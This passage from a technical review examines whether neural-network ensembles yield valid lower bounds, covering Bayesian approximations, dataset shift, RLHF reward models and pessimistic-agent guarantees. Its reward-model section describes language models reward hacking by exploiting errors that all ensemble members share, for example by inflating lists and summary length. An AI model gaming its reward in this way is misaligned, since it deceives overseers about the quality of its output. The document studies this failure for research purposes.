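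*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends the Bayesian reading by linking ensembles to empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the prior. But such a link is easy to make if the prior can be anything. If several networks fit the data equally well, a prior split equally among just those networks gives a posterior that is also split equally among them. A prior chosen this way does not represent what the agent believed before seeing the data, and it does not give the average coverage that a fixed prior does.

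### Giving each member its own prior

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add two sources of randomness to training. The simplest case shows why both are needed. Suppose that an unknown mean θ has a normal prior with variance τ², and that the agent has n rewards, each with noise variance σ². For each member, draw a value θ̃ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every reward to get ỹᵢ, and find the θ that minimises

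Σ(ỹᵢ − θ)² + (σ²/τ²)(θ − θ̃)².

The solution is

θ = ( Σỹᵢ/σ² + θ̃/τ² ) / ( n/σ² + 1/τ² ).

Across ensemble members, the numerator has variance n/σ² + 1/τ². The first term comes from the added noise and the second from the prior draws. Dividing by the square of the denominator gives 1/(n/σ² + 1/τ²), which is the posterior variance. The average across members is the posterior mean, so each member is a draw from the posterior. Osband and colleagues prove this for linear models with a normal prior and normal noise.

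Osband and colleagues give each member of a neural network ensemble a second network with fixed random weights, called a prior function. The trainable network learns what to add to the prior function to fit the data. Where there is little data, the prior function still affects the prediction, so the members disagree. Without prior functions, an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may predict zero everywhere, even for untried actions. Osband and colleagues do not claim that the result is an exact posterior for nonlinear networks. Their experiments show that the method helps agents explore, which is a different use of uncertainty from computing a lower bound.

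Pearce and colleagues use a related method called anchored ensembling, which pulls each member's weights towards its own random anchor, drawn from the prior, and leaves the data unchanged. In the one-parameter example, leaving the data unchanged removes the noise term from the numerator's variance. If v is the posterior variance, the members' variance is v·(v/τ²), which is too small whenever the agent has data. With σ = τ = 1 and ten rewards, the spread is 30% of the posterior's. The mean minus 1.645 times this spread is then the 31% quantile of the posterior, not the 5% quantile.

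A wider distribution of anchors would correct the error, but choosing it requires knowing how precisely the data determine the weights. Pearce and colleagues say that this is infeasible except in the simplest models. They prove that, assuming normal distributions throughout, anchors drawn from the prior still give the exact posterior in two cases. One is a weight about which the training data provide no information, since v then equals τ². The other is a group of perfectly correlated weights, where a change in one can cancel a change in another. They argue that both cases partly occur in neural networks, and in small regression problems their ensembles look much like exact posteriors. For a pessimistic agent, the theory suggests that anchoring works best for options with no relevant data and may under-penalise options with a few records.

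*Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) likewise notes that ensembles with both perturbed data and random anchors match the posterior exactly only in the linear-Gaussian case. It checks the frequentist coverage of its credible intervals separately.

### Pushing the members apart

Another repair makes the members interact during training. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021), the weights wᵢ of each member follow

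wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [ ∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) ],

where ε is the step size and k is a measure of similarity that falls with distance. The first term in the brackets moves the member towards weights with higher posterior density. The second estimates how fast the members become more crowded in each direction, and subtracting it moves the member away from the others. The two balance when the density of members matches the posterior density. The estimate of crowding is exact only in the limit of infinitely many members, so the proof says little about an ensemble of five.

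Members with different weights can also make identical predictions, in which case keeping their weights apart achieves nothing. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore try a version that pushes the predictions apart. In a regression problem with one input, this version comes closer to a sampled posterior than ordinary ensembles do. Ordinary ensembles and ensembles that push the weights apart both show too little uncertainty, especially in the gap between two groups of data points.

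Wild and colleagues analyse a different repulsive ensemble, with added noise, and prove that it converges as the number of members and the training time grow. The limit is generally not the ordinary posterior, because it minimises an objective with an extra repulsion term.

### What disagreement measures in very large networks

Modern networks often have more weights than data points and can fit their training data exactly. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study a simplified version in which each ensemble member has D random, fixed features and training adjusts only their weights. All members are trained on the same N data points, with N smaller than D, but each has its own features.

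They prove that the average of infinitely many such models is the same as one model with infinitely many features. The members' variance at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinite model's. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model were larger, not how much it would change with more data.

In one special case, the variance is also proportional to a posterior variance. If the features behave like independent normal variables, it equals

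(posterior variance of a Gaussian process) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1).

A Gaussian process is a standard Bayesian model for unknown functions. The norm ‖h‖ measures the size and complexity of the fitted function h. Even in this case, the ensemble's spread has the wrong scale for a credible bound. With six data points, increasing the number of features from 200 to 2,000 divides the ensemble's standard deviation by 3.2, although the data and the Gaussian process posterior are unchanged. A fixed multiple of the spread therefore corresponds to a different posterior quantile at each model size.

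With more realistic features, the two variances are not even proportional. Dern and colleagues compare them for six data points and 200 features of a common type (ReLU), and find that they differ substantially across the range of inputs. An agent could then penalise the wrong options whatever the value of β.

Real networks also train their features, so the theory is only a guide. Its models also behave as if their trainable weights started at zero, and their disagreement vanishes as the models grow. Ghasemipour and colleagues instead analyse infinitely wide networks that start with random predictions. These networks still disagree after training because each one keeps part of its initial function away from the data. The initial weights then act somewhat like a prior, although people usually choose them to make training work rather than to express a belief.

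In both analyses, networks that fit their targets exactly must agree at every recorded input, however noisy the record. Rashidinejad and colleagues argued against the greedy rule with a case in which a poor option was tried once and happened to give a reward of 1. Every network in the ensemble would predict 1 for that option, so the agent would subtract nothing from the estimate. Disagreement among such networks can show that data are missing, but not that one lucky result is weak evidence. Stopping training early can prevent an exact fit, but it does not ensure that the remaining disagreement is the right size.

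### Comparisons with sampled posteriors

The most direct test is to compare an ensemble with a posterior computed by brute force. The usual method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights and, if run long enough, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that some runs in the largest such experiment, on an image-recognition dataset, needed more than 60 million passes through the data. Other researchers have questioned whether even these runs explored the whole posterior. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats these runs as the gold standard and concludes that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the posterior.

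Other comparisons score the predictions instead of measuring the distance to the posterior, and their results are mixed. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) finds that sampling, with 1,000 samples per run, gives better predictions and uncertainty estimates overall than a ten-member ensemble and two other approximations. In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), which studies networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction, an ordinary ensemble achieves most of the possible improvement, and samplers that explore the neighbourhood of a single good fit achieve less. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* likewise finds that, on data like the training data, large ordinary ensembles generally do at least as well as ensembles of Bayesian networks.

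A good predictive score is weak evidence that an ensemble matches the posterior. Wild and colleagues demonstrate this with an error function that has 2,000 local minima. They train twenty members with and without the changes that make an ensemble converge to its theoretical target. Sixteen of the twenty end up alone in a minimum, and their positions hardly depend on the method. With so few members, an ensemble with a theoretical guarantee can look the same as one without. On eight real datasets, neither kind is consistently better.

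Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid long sampling runs on unknown functions by generating the answers themselves. They take real inputs from 13 datasets and draw the function to be learned from a known prior, so the correct posterior is available for comparison. For squared error, they divide the uncertainty about a prediction into two parts:

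posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)².

Of the 17 methods tested, the two that come closest to the true uncertainty are based on Gaussian processes. Most of the methods follow the posterior variance more closely than the total, and so miss the error in the prediction. That error would make a lower bound wrong even if the ensemble's spread were exactly right. If the ensemble's mean were one posterior standard deviation too high, its nominal 5% bound would be the 26% quantile of a normal posterior.

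### When a pessimistic target produces optimism

In long tasks, an ensemble has a further difficulty, because the members learn partly from their own estimates. Each member Qᵢ estimates the return from taking an action in a state. For a recorded move with reward r, next state s′ and next action a′, the agent trains Qᵢ towards a target. Ghasemipour and colleagues compare two choices:

Independent: r + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

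Shared: r + γ[ mean of Q(s′, a′) − spread of Q(s′, a′) ]

With independent targets, each ensemble member learns from its own estimates, and the agent subtracts the spread only at the end. With shared targets, the agent subtracts the spread at every step and trains all members towards the same target. The shared version looks more cautious, and many algorithms have used it or a variant that uses the lowest member's estimate.

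It can nevertheless raise the final estimate. When training lowers the prediction at one input, it changes the predictions at others, and some of them may rise. A penalty applied to the target at one state and action can therefore become a bonus somewhere else. In very wide networks, a matrix C describes these effects. Let dᵢ be the list of member i's deviations from the ensemble mean after a single round of training, and let B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … carry the effects through later steps. After many rounds, the amounts subtracted are

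Independent: √( average of (B dᵢ)² )

Shared: B √( average of dᵢ² )

The first is the square root of an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. In the second, B multiplies the spreads after the square root, and B can have negative entries.

For example, suppose that γ = 0.5 and that the value at input 1 depends on the value at input 2 with weight −1. The initial spreads are 1 at input 1 and 4 at input 2, and the deviations at the two inputs are uncorrelated. With shared targets, the penalty at input 1 is 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the "pessimistic" estimate is 1 higher than it would be with no penalty. With independent targets, the penalty is √(1² + (0.5 × 4)²) ≈ 2.2.

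Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for this effect in small random problems with linear models. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the calculation might diverge. Of the rest, 221 had a negative penalty for at least one state and action. They also compared shared and independent targets on the AntMaze tasks, using two versions of the code that differ by only two lines. Agents with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 ensemble members. With independent targets, the average score on one large maze was 46.8 with 4 members and 72.6 with 64, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method they list.

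Shared targets can work. On simulated walking and running, targets based on the lowest estimate among four members did as well as independent ones, but with 64 members performance fell sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. Nguyen and colleagues still train towards the lowest member's estimate, combine it with other safeguards, and report state-of-the-art results. They also save computation by having the members share most of their weights, although ensembles that shared weights were unreliable on AntMaze in the earlier experiments.

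Independent targets guarantee only that the bound is no higher than the ensemble's mean. If every member's estimate for an action is too high, the bound may still be above the true value. Ghasemipour and colleagues themselves add a second penalty, on actions unlike those in the data, when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour. Their benchmarks measure the return the policy earns, not how often the bound holds.

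### Which promise can an ensemble bound make?

An ordinary ensemble gives neither a credible bound nor a confidence bound, even when the agent will face the same kinds of cases that appear in its data.

A frequentist guarantee concerns how often a bound would hold across repeated datasets. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish variation between training runs on one dataset from variation between datasets, and an ordinary ensemble shows only variation between training runs. Bootstrapping, which trains each member on a resampled version of the data, captures some of the variation between datasets but does not guarantee coverage in small samples. Suppose an option has a true success rate of 0.9. It succeeds in all ten trials 35% of the time, and every resampled dataset then contains only successes. Each member of a one-parameter ensemble predicts 1, so the spread is zero and the lower bound is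 1, above the true rate, whatever multiple of the spread the agent subtracts. The bound's coverage therefore cannot exceed 65%.

An ensemble can provide the Bayesian guarantee under restrictive conditions. In a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, members trained with perturbed data and random priors are independent posterior draws. The true value then falls below the lowest of nineteen members 5% of the time on average, provided that the prior and model are right. Realistic networks meet none of these conditions, and the results above do not bound the resulting error. Ni and colleagues are therefore making a modelling assumption when they treat their 100 networks as an empirical posterior.

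Haußmann and colleagues say that ensembles rely on empirical validation and heuristic calibration. An agent can hold back some of its data, check how often the bound is too high on that data, and adjust β. This supports a claim about the average error rate on similar cases, but it does not establish 95% posterior probability for a particular option or 95% coverage for every possible truth.

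## What happens to ensemble-based bounds under dataset shift?

Calibrating an ensemble bound on held-out data helps only with cases like those in the data. Under dataset shift, the agent meets cases that differ from them. The ensemble's members often disagree more on these cases, but their errors can grow faster than their disagreement. The bound then fails more often than its nominal failure rate.

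### Why choosing creates shift

Dataset shift can come from outside the agent, as when a hospital replaces its scanner, but an agent also creates shift by acting on what it has learned. Suppose doctors recorded results for drug doses between 1 and 3, and larger doses worked better, but the true benefit peaks at a dose of 4 and then falls. Networks trained on these records may continue the upward trend past 3. An agent that picks the dose with the highest estimate would then choose the largest one available, well outside the recorded range. The networks would have been accurate if the agent had chosen doses as the doctors did.

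In tasks with many steps, the problem begins during training. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026), a paper on offline control, describes how the agent values a recorded action partly by the estimated value of the action that looks best in the next state. If the data contain no examples of that next action, its estimate may be far too high, and the error then raises the estimates for earlier actions. An agent that could collect more data would try the action and correct the mistake.

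### Errors that all members share

Networks that extrapolate in the same way share errors, and a simple model shows how much this weakens a bound. Let the error of member i be A + Bᵢ, where A is common to all members and Bᵢ is specific to member i. A and all the Bᵢ are independent and normal with mean zero. Each member's error has variance 1, and a share c of it comes from A.

In a large ensemble the individual errors average out, so the ensemble's mean is wrong by A, which has standard deviation √c. The spread between members is √(1 − c), because A moves them all together. The nominal 95% bound is the mean minus 1.645√(1 − c). It holds when A is no larger than the amount subtracted, which has probability

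Φ( 1.645 √( (1 − c)/c ) ).

| Share of error variance common to all members | Coverage of the nominal 95% bound | Standard deviations to subtract for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.6 |
| 75% | 83% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 71% | 4.9 |
| 96% | 63% | 8.1 |
| 99% | 57% | 16.4 |

The bound has the right coverage when members share 50% of their error variance, but only by coincidence. As that share approaches 100%, coverage falls towards 50%, which is what the agent would get by subtracting nothing. Adding members would not help, since the calculation already assumes a large ensemble. Subtracting eight standard deviations, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did in some experiments, would be about right if members shared 96% of their error variance.

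Choosing the option with the highest lower bound makes undercoverage worse. Suppose twenty options are equally good, their errors are independent, and each bound holds 75% of the time. The chosen option's bound holds only if all twenty bounds hold, which happens about 0.3% of the time, compared with 36% if each bound held 95% of the time.

An agent can estimate the common share on held-out data, where it can compare predictions with results, but the share may be higher on other data. There is some evidence that shared error is a problem in practice. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving with ensembles that predict human preferences between texts. The ensembles' uncertainty was only weakly related to their error, which Gleave and Irving attributed partly to building every member from the same language model.

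### What the standard benchmark measured

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the best-known measurements of ensembles under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly altered data. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five intensities. They also rotated and shifted handwritten digits, tested a text classifier on topics absent from its training data, and replaced random entries in a dataset of 37 million advertising records from Criteo.

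They compared ensembles of ten networks with a single network and several other methods, including temperature scaling and dropout. Temperature scaling adjusts a network's confidence by one factor, fitted on held-out data. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and averages the resulting predictions. The main measure of reliability was expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a classifier is always 90% confident and is right 80% of the time, its calibration error is 0.10.

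The table gives the median error over the altered test sets, followed by the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

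Ensembles were the most reliable method on heavily distorted photographs, and five members gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect, so size alone does not explain the advantage. But ensembles were no better calibrated than a single network on the advertising data, and another approximate Bayesian method did better on the digits under heavy shift.

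Ovadia and colleagues conclude that every method's uncertainty estimates get worse as the shift increases, including the highest-ranked method's. In a further test on DNA sequences, some from classes of bacteria absent from the training data, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it was at least 90% confident.

The study mainly measured the confidence and accuracy of the members' averaged prediction, but later papers sometimes cite it for a stronger claim. Upadhyay, for example, cites it as showing that members disagree little on familiar data and a lot on unfamiliar data. The averaged prediction did become less certain on unfamiliar text, but that can happen when the members all agree and each is unsure. The tests also concern probabilities of class labels, so they are only indirect evidence about lower bounds on the value of actions.

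Newer benchmarks show the same pattern. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble's calibration error on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.007 on undistorted images to 0.206 under the strongest distortions, while accuracy falls from 95% to 58%. The ensemble is still the best of the four methods tested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines classifiers for Earth-observation images. For one model under heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changes the calibration error, which is 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. Ensembles help somewhat but remain badly calibrated. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halves the overconfidence, at similar accuracy.

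### When an accurate posterior does worse

Ensembles only approximate a posterior, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that a more accurate posterior can do worse under shift. They sampled networks from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and averaged their predictions. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single fitted network. On the most heavily pixelated images, the average was right 44% of the time and the single network 69%.

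Handwritten digits illustrate the cause. The corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image, so the weights that multiply them have no effect on the network's predictions. The data therefore contain no information about these weights, and their posterior is the same as their prior, usually a normal distribution around zero. If noise in images seen after training makes the corner pixels nonzero, each sampled network multiplies them by random weights. Suppose 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Every unit in the first layer then receives a random addition with standard deviation 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5.

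Ordinary training looks for the single most probable set of weights. For a weight that doesn't affect the fit, the most probable value is the peak of the prior, which is zero, so the fitted network ignores the corners. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data. Noise tends to change these sums, while rotating or stretching an image tends to preserve them. This matches the experiments, in which the Bayesian networks were especially vulnerable to noise.

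The proof applies to the exact posterior, so the approximation is not the cause here. Under the prior, corner pixels are as likely to matter as any others, which is a poor assumption about images. To test this, Izmailov and colleagues kept the sampling method but changed the prior, giving low variance to weights in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. Accuracy under shift improved substantially and became competitive with ensembles, though it was still below a single network's on one contrast distortion.

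An ensemble is robust to this kind of noise because each member is a fitted network whose output does not depend on the unused inputs. Predictions from a posterior under the usual prior would depend on them, so the ensemble's success on the benchmarks is not evidence that it approximates that posterior well.

Ignoring a new input can be unsafe. Suppose a laboratory result was zero for every patient in the records, and the value of a treatment changes by w for each unit of that result. With a standard normal prior, the posterior for w is still standard normal. For a patient whose result is 1, this adds 1 to the posterior variance of the treatment's value and lowers the credible bound. Ensemble members trained with a penalty on large weights all set w to zero, so their disagreement does not change. If w is −1, they all overestimate the treatment's value by 1.

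In this linear example, the extra uncertainty leaves the posterior mean unchanged. In a neural network, it can also distort the mean, which is why accuracy suffered in the experiments. But these experiments measured only accuracy, not lower bounds. A pessimistic agent may benefit from a posterior that is very uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, even if its mean prediction is poor.

### Reward models that agree on the wrong answer

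Language-model training is a clear example of an agent causing its own dataset shift. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines what a good fit to the comparisons guarantees once the language model is trained to maximise the predicted reward. Reward hacking occurs when the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates.

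Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they pretrained five networks on general text with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on each task. The 25 models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, for example, accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

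The reward models disagreed much more when used to choose responses. Given 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining chose different responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, but each also overrated the responses that the other ranked highest. Optimising the language model against one reward model increased disagreement between the reward models.

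Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models selected better summaries than a single model did. They sampled many summaries, picked the one with the highest reward, and measured how often a larger reward model scored it above an ordinary summary. The rate was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Evaluation with a separate language model, which was not trained on those comparisons, also favoured ensembles but revealed more reward hacking.

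These percentages are for the members' mean reward. Subtracting a standard deviation from the mean made little difference overall, and taking the lowest reward was generally worse. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out individual members' errors rather than from pessimism.

Some reward hacking persisted with an ensemble because every reward model gave it high rewards. The share of assistant responses that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can move responses into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors.

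A better formula for combining the members cannot fix this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward

−β log( average of e^(−r/β) ),

where r is a member's reward and β sets the degree of caution. The formula approaches the mean for large β and the lowest reward for small β. For normally distributed rewards it is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. But if all members give the same reward, the formula returns that reward for every β, even if it is far too high.

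### Does conservative training increase reward hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that conservatism before deployment can make later reward hacking worse. They trained the language model Qwen3-14B on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, which here means staying close to the original model, not subtracting an ensemble's spread. They then trained each version further on mathematics problems, using the average reward from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, and compared this reward with the share of correct answers.

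Sahoo and colleagues' measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. Average disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 and 2.09. The researchers suggest that conservative training makes responses less varied and easier to push into the reward models' blind spots.

The evidence for this is weak because the experiment has only three settings and no error bars. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the perfect rank correlation cannot justify the reported p-value below 0.05. The conservatism setting also controls a penalty during the second stage of training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage.

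The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It divides predicted and true reward by their starting sizes, then adds up the gap between them over the periods when the gap is positive. The gap was negative most of the time, so true reward had usually grown more than predicted reward, relative to starting size. In the least conservative run, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

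The proposed mechanism also has problems. The variety of the model's word choices (its entropy) was 0.81 to 0.82 at all three levels of conservatism. The paper states that this variety cannot rise with conservatism, but its appendix derives the opposite. The most conservative model's responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data, rather than further from it. The experiment raises a reasonable doubt about whether staying near the data is enough to prevent reward hacking, but it does not test a lower bound.

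### Rescaling the spread on held-out data

UNIQ is an attempt to calibrate an ensemble for offline control. It trains several value networks and sets aside 20% of the data. For each recorded move in that part, from state s to state s′ with reward r, it computes the Bellman residual

| r + γV(s′) − V(s) |,

where V is the ensemble's average value estimate. This measures how far the estimates for two successive states are from being consistent. UNIQ takes the 90% quantile of these residuals, q, and divides the ensemble's spread in every state by q. Where the result is high, the agent learns a more cautious value. UNIQ can also subtract κ times the original spread from the value estimates it uses for training.

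On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, UNIQ has an average score of 85.2, compared with 81.6 for IQL, which it builds on, and 92.9 for EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble. Upadhyay presents UNIQ as an alternative that needs less computation and does not claim that it performs best overall.

Calibration is less clearly responsible for the gain. Upadhyay reports that removing calibration lowers the score from 59.3 to 16.1 on one dataset for a hopping robot. But the full method used no direct penalty on that dataset (κ = 0), while the version without calibration used κ = 1. At κ = 1, the calibrated version scores 13.7, slightly below the uncalibrated one. A version with a single network, whose spread is always zero, averages 59.1 on the four datasets in this test, almost the same as the full method's 59.4. These comparisons use only one random seed.

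The best κ differed between datasets, and the best degree of pessimism can also depend on the shift. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents train on a fixed dataset and then keep learning after deployment. The most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, and the most optimistic one did best when the dynamics and rewards changed. An agent that cannot keep learning would have less to gain from optimism.

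UNIQ's quantile comes from split conformal prediction, which has a coverage guarantee. Suppose there are 99 held-out residuals and the threshold is the 90th smallest. A new residual from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, however poor the networks are.

This guarantee covers the residual, not the error in the value estimate. If the estimates are too high by 10 in every state and γ is 0.99, the quantity inside the residual changes by only 0.1, because the error appears on both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels. The guarantee also applies only to an average over recorded moves. As Upadhyay acknowledges, dividing by q adjusts the overall scale and gives no guarantee for a particular state. If all the networks agree on a wrong value, the spread is zero before and after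 rescaling.

Once the distribution shifts, even the guarantee for the residual no longer holds. The shared-error model shows how a careful calibration can fail. If the common share is 75% on held-out data, the agent can subtract 2.85 standard deviations and get 95% coverage. If the share is 96% in deployment, the same penalty gives 72% coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies conformal calibration to reward models and faces the same difficulty because, as it notes, language models drift outside the reward model's training data as they learn.

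### Does a frequentist bound fare better?

Conformal prediction is a frequentist method whose guarantee is an average over the training distribution, so the guarantee may not hold after a shift. Suppose a bound fails in 10% of held-out cases, and all the failures are in one kind of case that makes up 10% of the data. If the agent's policy leads to that kind of case half the time, the bound fails half the time. In general, if the agent meets every kind of case at most C times as often as the data contain it, the failure rate is at most C times 10%. This limit is uninformative once C reaches 10, where it equals 100%, and no finite C exists if the agent meets cases that never occur in the data.

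A known shift is easier to handle. Upadhyay mentions a method by Tibshirani and colleagues that weights each held-out case by how much more often it will occur in use. The agent has to know or estimate these weights, and weighting can't make up for cases missing from the held-out data.

A separate confidence bound for each option is more robust than an ensemble. The Clopper–Pearson bound on an option's success rate does not depend on how often the agent will choose that option, so it remains valid when the agent's own choices cause the shift, provided that the bounds hold for all options at once. An untried option gets a bound of zero, so the agent never overrates it, whereas the members of an ensemble can all give an untried option the same high estimate.

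This kind of protection is hard to extend to large problems, where most situations occur at most once. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Iwaki and Osogami, 2026) derives a confidence margin for one step of estimating a quantile of the return. The margin is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of records for the state and action, so the margin with one record is ten times as large as with 100. But the margin also depends on the unknown density of the returns, so the agent can't compute it. The paper's algorithm instead subtracts a tuned multiple of the spread among ten networks. That spread doesn't necessarily grow as N shrinks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the algorithm.

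Neither the Bayesian nor the frequentist bound is safe if the success rates themselves change. Suppose the new option succeeds 70% of the time when the agent collects its data but only 55% of the time in use. After ten trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound is above 0.55 if there were nine or ten successes, which happens 15% of the time. The credible bound with a uniform prior fails on the same datasets. With 100 trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound is above 0.55 in 92% of datasets, because more data make the agent more certain of a rate that no longer applies. To restore the guarantee, the agent has to assume a limit on how far the rate can fall, such as 0.15, and subtract that amount from either bound. However, the agent cannot use the original data to check whether that limit is right.

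## Can a prior and a worst-case guarantee be combined?

An agent may want to use a prior without depending on it completely. It can plan for the worst model that is plausible under its posterior, or work with several priors at once. It can also keep a frequentist guarantee and use the prior only to decide where the bound should be tight. Only this last approach keeps its stated coverage when the prior is badly wrong, but a good prior improves the bound little when there is a single option.

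### The worst case among plausible world-models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with a countable set of world-models. Each world-model is a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and the response may depend on the whole history so far. The agent gives every world-model a positive prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

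At each step, the agent ranks the world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a set in that order until their total weight exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. Suppose four world-models have weights of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A new policy is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 under them, while an old policy is worth 0.5 under all four. With β = 85%, the agent considers only the first two world-models and picks the new policy. With β = 95%, it also considers the third and keeps the old policy.

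Unlike an offline agent, this one keeps collecting data, but pessimism discourages it from trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action when the agent asks. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if that worst-case value is zero.

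Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time.

### Events that have never happened

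The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as an accident the designers did not foresee. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but a program must be able to recognise E within the computing limits that define the set of world-models.

The proof uses a pessimistic twin of the true world, which behaves exactly like the true world until E happens and gives no reward from then on. Before E happens, both predict the same data, so the ratio c of the twin's weight to the true world's stays fixed. The world-models that the agent leaves out weigh less than 1 − β in total, so a twin with at least that much weight must be in the agent's set. Any policy that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

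The remaining danger is that misleading data make the truth and its twin lose weight together. A standard result on martingales limits this risk: the chance that the truth's posterior weight ever falls below a fraction δ of its prior weight is at most δ. If w is the truth's prior weight, it follows that

P( the agent is ever the first to cause E ) ≤ (1 − β) / (c·w).

This probability is over histories in the true world, so the guarantee is frequentist, but its strength depends on the prior. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, β has to be 0.9999995 to keep the risk below 5%. At β = 0.95, the formula gives a bound of 5,000, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. If w is zero, no β is high enough, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a weight from zero.

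Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent can first learn from a long period in which the mentor chooses the actions, which would make w quite large in practice. If w rose to 0.5, a β of 0.99975 would be enough in the example. But this experience would not raise c, because no data can distinguish the truth from its twin until E happens.

The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave any unprecedented improvement to the mentor. The agent is intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as a model for practical approximations.

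### A guardrail built from cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same martingale result to veto single actions instead of choosing a whole policy. Each theory in a countable set assigns a probability of harm to each proposed action. The paper's guardrail takes the highest probability assigned by any plausible theory and rejects the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

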